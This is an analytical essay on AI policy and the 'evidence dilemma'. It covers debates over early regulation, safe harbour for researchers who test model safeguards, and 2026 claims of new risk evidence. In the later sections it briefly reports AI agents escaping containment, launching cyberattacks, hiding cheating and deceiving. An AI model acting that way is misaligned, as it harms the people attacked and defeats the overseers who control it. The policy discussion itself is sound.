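*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to Derek Thompson, a writer who accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their calm about its dangers. Thompson argued that even developers do not know what their models will be able to do, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people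 because of anticipated harms, burdens companies other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later withdrew most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the practical argument that restrictions gain very little time, because rivals can match the most advanced models within months. Whether a few months matter depends on what defenders can do in that time. A four-month head start is enough for a software company that needs three months to repair the flaws a new model finds, but it does almost nothing for a hospital that needs two years to replace its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help in the short run. They also admit that governments have invested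 little in resilience so far, which they blame partly on slow American policymaking.

That admission matters for the evidence dilemma because resilience is itself early action, and a government that has neglected it cannot cite it as a reason not to impose restrictions. The objection does show that the measures the report calls "pre-emptive" are not all alike. Screening synthetic DNA orders on thin evidence costs some money, while licensing AI research on thin evidence also reduces freedom and competition.

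### Policies that protect and produce evidence

Governments may not have to choose between acting and waiting if a policy can both reduce a danger and show how large it is. Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, made this argument in Science in July 2025. They quote the evidence dilemma from the 2025 report and reply that policymakers need not stay idle while the evidence is incomplete. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Stanford HAI, the university institute where Bommasani works, describes Bengio's report as "the starting point" for gathering credible evidence. So the reply comes from people who accept most of the report, some of whom helped produce it.

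The article's first objection is that the dilemma doesn't account for disagreement between fields about what counts as evidence. Health officials usually mean randomised trials or observational data, while economists also accept forecasts from theoretical models. Medicine has a formal system, GRADE, for rating the quality of a body of evidence, but AI policy has nothing similar. Two officials waiting for "stronger evidence" could therefore be waiting for different things.

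To produce evidence faster, Bommasani and his co-authors propose much of what the California report had recommended in June, including more disclosure, incident reports and legal protection for outside researchers. They also say developers should publish the conditions of any pre-release tests, such as who paid the testers and how long they had. Researchers need legal protection because measuring how easily people can misuse a model often requires breaking through its safeguards. In 2024 some 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for this protection.

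The proposal about researchers fits the objection best, because the same action protects people and adds to the evidence. When an outsider finds a way around a safeguard and reports it, the company can fix the fault and everyone else learns that it existed. Disclosure and incident reports protect people less directly, since somebody has to read them and respond.

The article also recommends that governments strengthen defences against threats that exist without AI. Weak computer security is already a problem, and an attacker who wants to make a pathogen has to buy biological materials whether or not a chatbot helped with the plan. Stronger defences would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the danger, so the usual fear of paying for protection against something that never comes does not apply. In the earlier cost comparison, their net cost is zero or less, and governments can adopt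 them without knowing the probability of an AI disaster.

For this class of measures the objection succeeds and there is no dilemma. Bengio's team allowed for such cases, since it wrote that governments will often, not always, face the choice. For expensive or restrictive measures, the objection only makes the choice easier. Better reporting shortens the time it takes to learn about a danger, but not the time it takes to build a defence, and it cannot guarantee a clear result. The laboratory trial of AI and novice biologists took about a year and settled little, so a government that had commissioned it to avoid making a decision would still have faced one.

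The 20 researchers seem to know that they have moved the problem. They write that future work should focus on the relationship between evidence and action, and they recommend protocols that set in advance how a government will respond to a given finding. People who disagree about when the evidence will come could still agree on the response. Fiscal and disaster policy already have such rules. But California, which borrowed many of the same ideas, adopted the reporting duties and left out the predetermined responses.

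LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, makes a related argument for "optionality", meaning that governments should preserve their ability to act in a broad range of scenarios. The argument rests on assumptions that many sceptics would question, including that there is a real possibility of AI as significant as the industrial revolution arriving within ten years. A government that accepts these assumptions has good reason to build expertise and legal powers before it knows how it will use them. Critics like Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that governments rarely leave new powers unused.

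### Future risks and documented harms

The objection that future dangers crowd out present ones dates back to the start of the summits that produced the report. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley meeting, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks and shut out the people whom AI was already affecting at work and in public services. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's opening day. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

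Neither complaint was about the evidence dilemma, which had not yet been named. Ciarán Seoighe came closer when he asked for more on education and democracy in the Interim Report, although he did not say that future risks were the reason for the omission. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are "far more important" than catastrophes, because people with ordinary motives are enough to bring them about. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that the essay's case against early restrictions does not extend to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

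Part of the reply from the report's side is that the 2025 edition covered many present harms. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published the day the next edition appeared, lists deepfakes, manipulation and job losses among the 2026 edition's subjects. But that edition dropped the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, so the charge has more force against it than against the 2025 edition.

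Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether attention to one kind of danger reduces attention to the other. Their three survey experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern. This counts against the claim that public worry is a fixed quantity. It is weaker evidence about ministers and civil servants, whose time and budgets are more limited than the public's capacity to worry.

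There is some evidence in policy that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out other AI harms. SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk covers only single incidents, so it would exclude a biased system that wrongly refused benefits to 100,000 people one at a time. Still, Newsom signed a series of bills on narrower AI harms just before he vetoed SB 1047, so California did not have to neglect one kind of harm to deal with the other.

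A stronger version of the objection is that missing evidence is not the main reason for inaction. Evidence on scams and sexual images made without consent was already strong in January 2025, yet both have continued. If missing evidence were the main obstacle, governments should have dealt with these first. The 2026 report concedes that market failures and poor coordination also get in the way. The evidence dilemma describes why it is hard to act on new risks, but an official who relies on it alone may overestimate what better evidence would change.

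### Whether the evidence now suffices

By late 2026 some people thought the wait for evidence was over. Bengio had been moving toward this view for months. In the Transformer interview in February he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that signs of deception and cheating in leading models were now empirical. In the published text of his 23 September address, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he says that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, and that many independent experts had validated these findings. He calls the dangers "real and imminent".

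In his speech, Bengio does not mention the evidence dilemma or the report he chairs, but his demands amount to an answer to the dilemma. He wants governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicines and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release, which would put the burden of proof on developers. Bengio cannot give policy advice as Chair, but he gave this speech in his own name.

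A week earlier, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had written to its president. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* (2026) opens with "extreme concern" about the pace of AI and states that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026), they argued that AI models had reached the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. They therefore thought it "highly likely" that the models were comparably strong in cyber security, weapons control and biology, and would improve as fast in those fields. They warned that by the time the public noticed, it might be too late. The number of signatories later rose to almost 200.

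Like Bengio, the mathematicians argue about AI and not about the report, but their last point is the second half of the evidence dilemma, which they treat as decisive. Their expert testimony on mathematics is strong, but the step from mathematics to biology is a guess. A mathematical proof is text that a computer can check, so a model can practise on proofs millions of times, while the novices in the laboratory trial struggled with contamination and cell cultures. Evidence from the summer of 2026 supports the mathematicians much better on cyber security than on biology.

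In the same speech, Bengio concedes that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but says the severity of the risks is extraordinary. He is certain that agents have misbehaved but much less certain where this leads, and he asks governments to act because of how bad the outcome could be. People who held the middle view on loss of control gave almost the same reason in January 2025. The evidence now leaves no reasonable doubt that AI agents sometimes attack targets their developers did not choose, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

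Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which large AI companies favour safety rules because the rules hurt smaller competitors. Vance had voiced this suspicion in Paris, and the Romanian news site DCNews describes it in its report on an interview that Bengio gave to the Guardian. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk had all just supported a slower pace. Bengio replied that a slowdown would cost those companies money too, so self-interest did not obviously explain their support.

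His reply works for a slowdown but less well for licensing. A licence that costs $20 million to obtain would take 0.1% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The larger company could lose a little money and gain protection from smaller competitors. Governments could reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, but a small developer can also build a dangerous model.

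Concerns about capture bear on the choice of remedies, but they are not evidence that the risk is invented. The mathematicians' independence matters to whether it is. Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presented the letter as an answer to people who dismiss the danger as company hype. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with AI companies. That rule is stricter than the one many AI policy papers follow. Casper and his co-authors had criticised an earlier article by Bommasani's group because five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to industry. The version in *Science* lists such interests.

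The same scrutiny applies to Bengio. According to DCNews, the governments of Canada and Germany had just announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, the non-profit he founded, which is developing an AI system to act as a barrier against agents that get out of control. Bengio asked the Security Council for, among other things, work on AI that is "safe by design". He may well be right that such work is needed, and a non-profit pays no dividends, but he now has an institutional stake in one remedy. LawZero's funders also include Nvidia, whose chief executive was among those playing down the danger that month.

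Disagreement about what to do has hardly narrowed. At a September conference in Scotland, covered in The Standard's *King Charles warns tech bosses of 'existential dangers' of AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the recent cyber incidents might be the beginning of something worse. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that people had to "debunk some of the myths". Trump opposed a slowdown because he did not want the US to lose its lead over China. Those who were alarmed also disagreed with each other. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026), Craig Scott called for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project and noted that Bengio had written an open letter asking employees of the leading AI companies to consider leaving.

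These disputes persist because evidence of a danger does not show that a particular measure would work against it. The incidents of 2026 make it much harder to call action on AI agents unnecessary, but they do not show that licensing would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test at a company that would almost certainly have held a licence.
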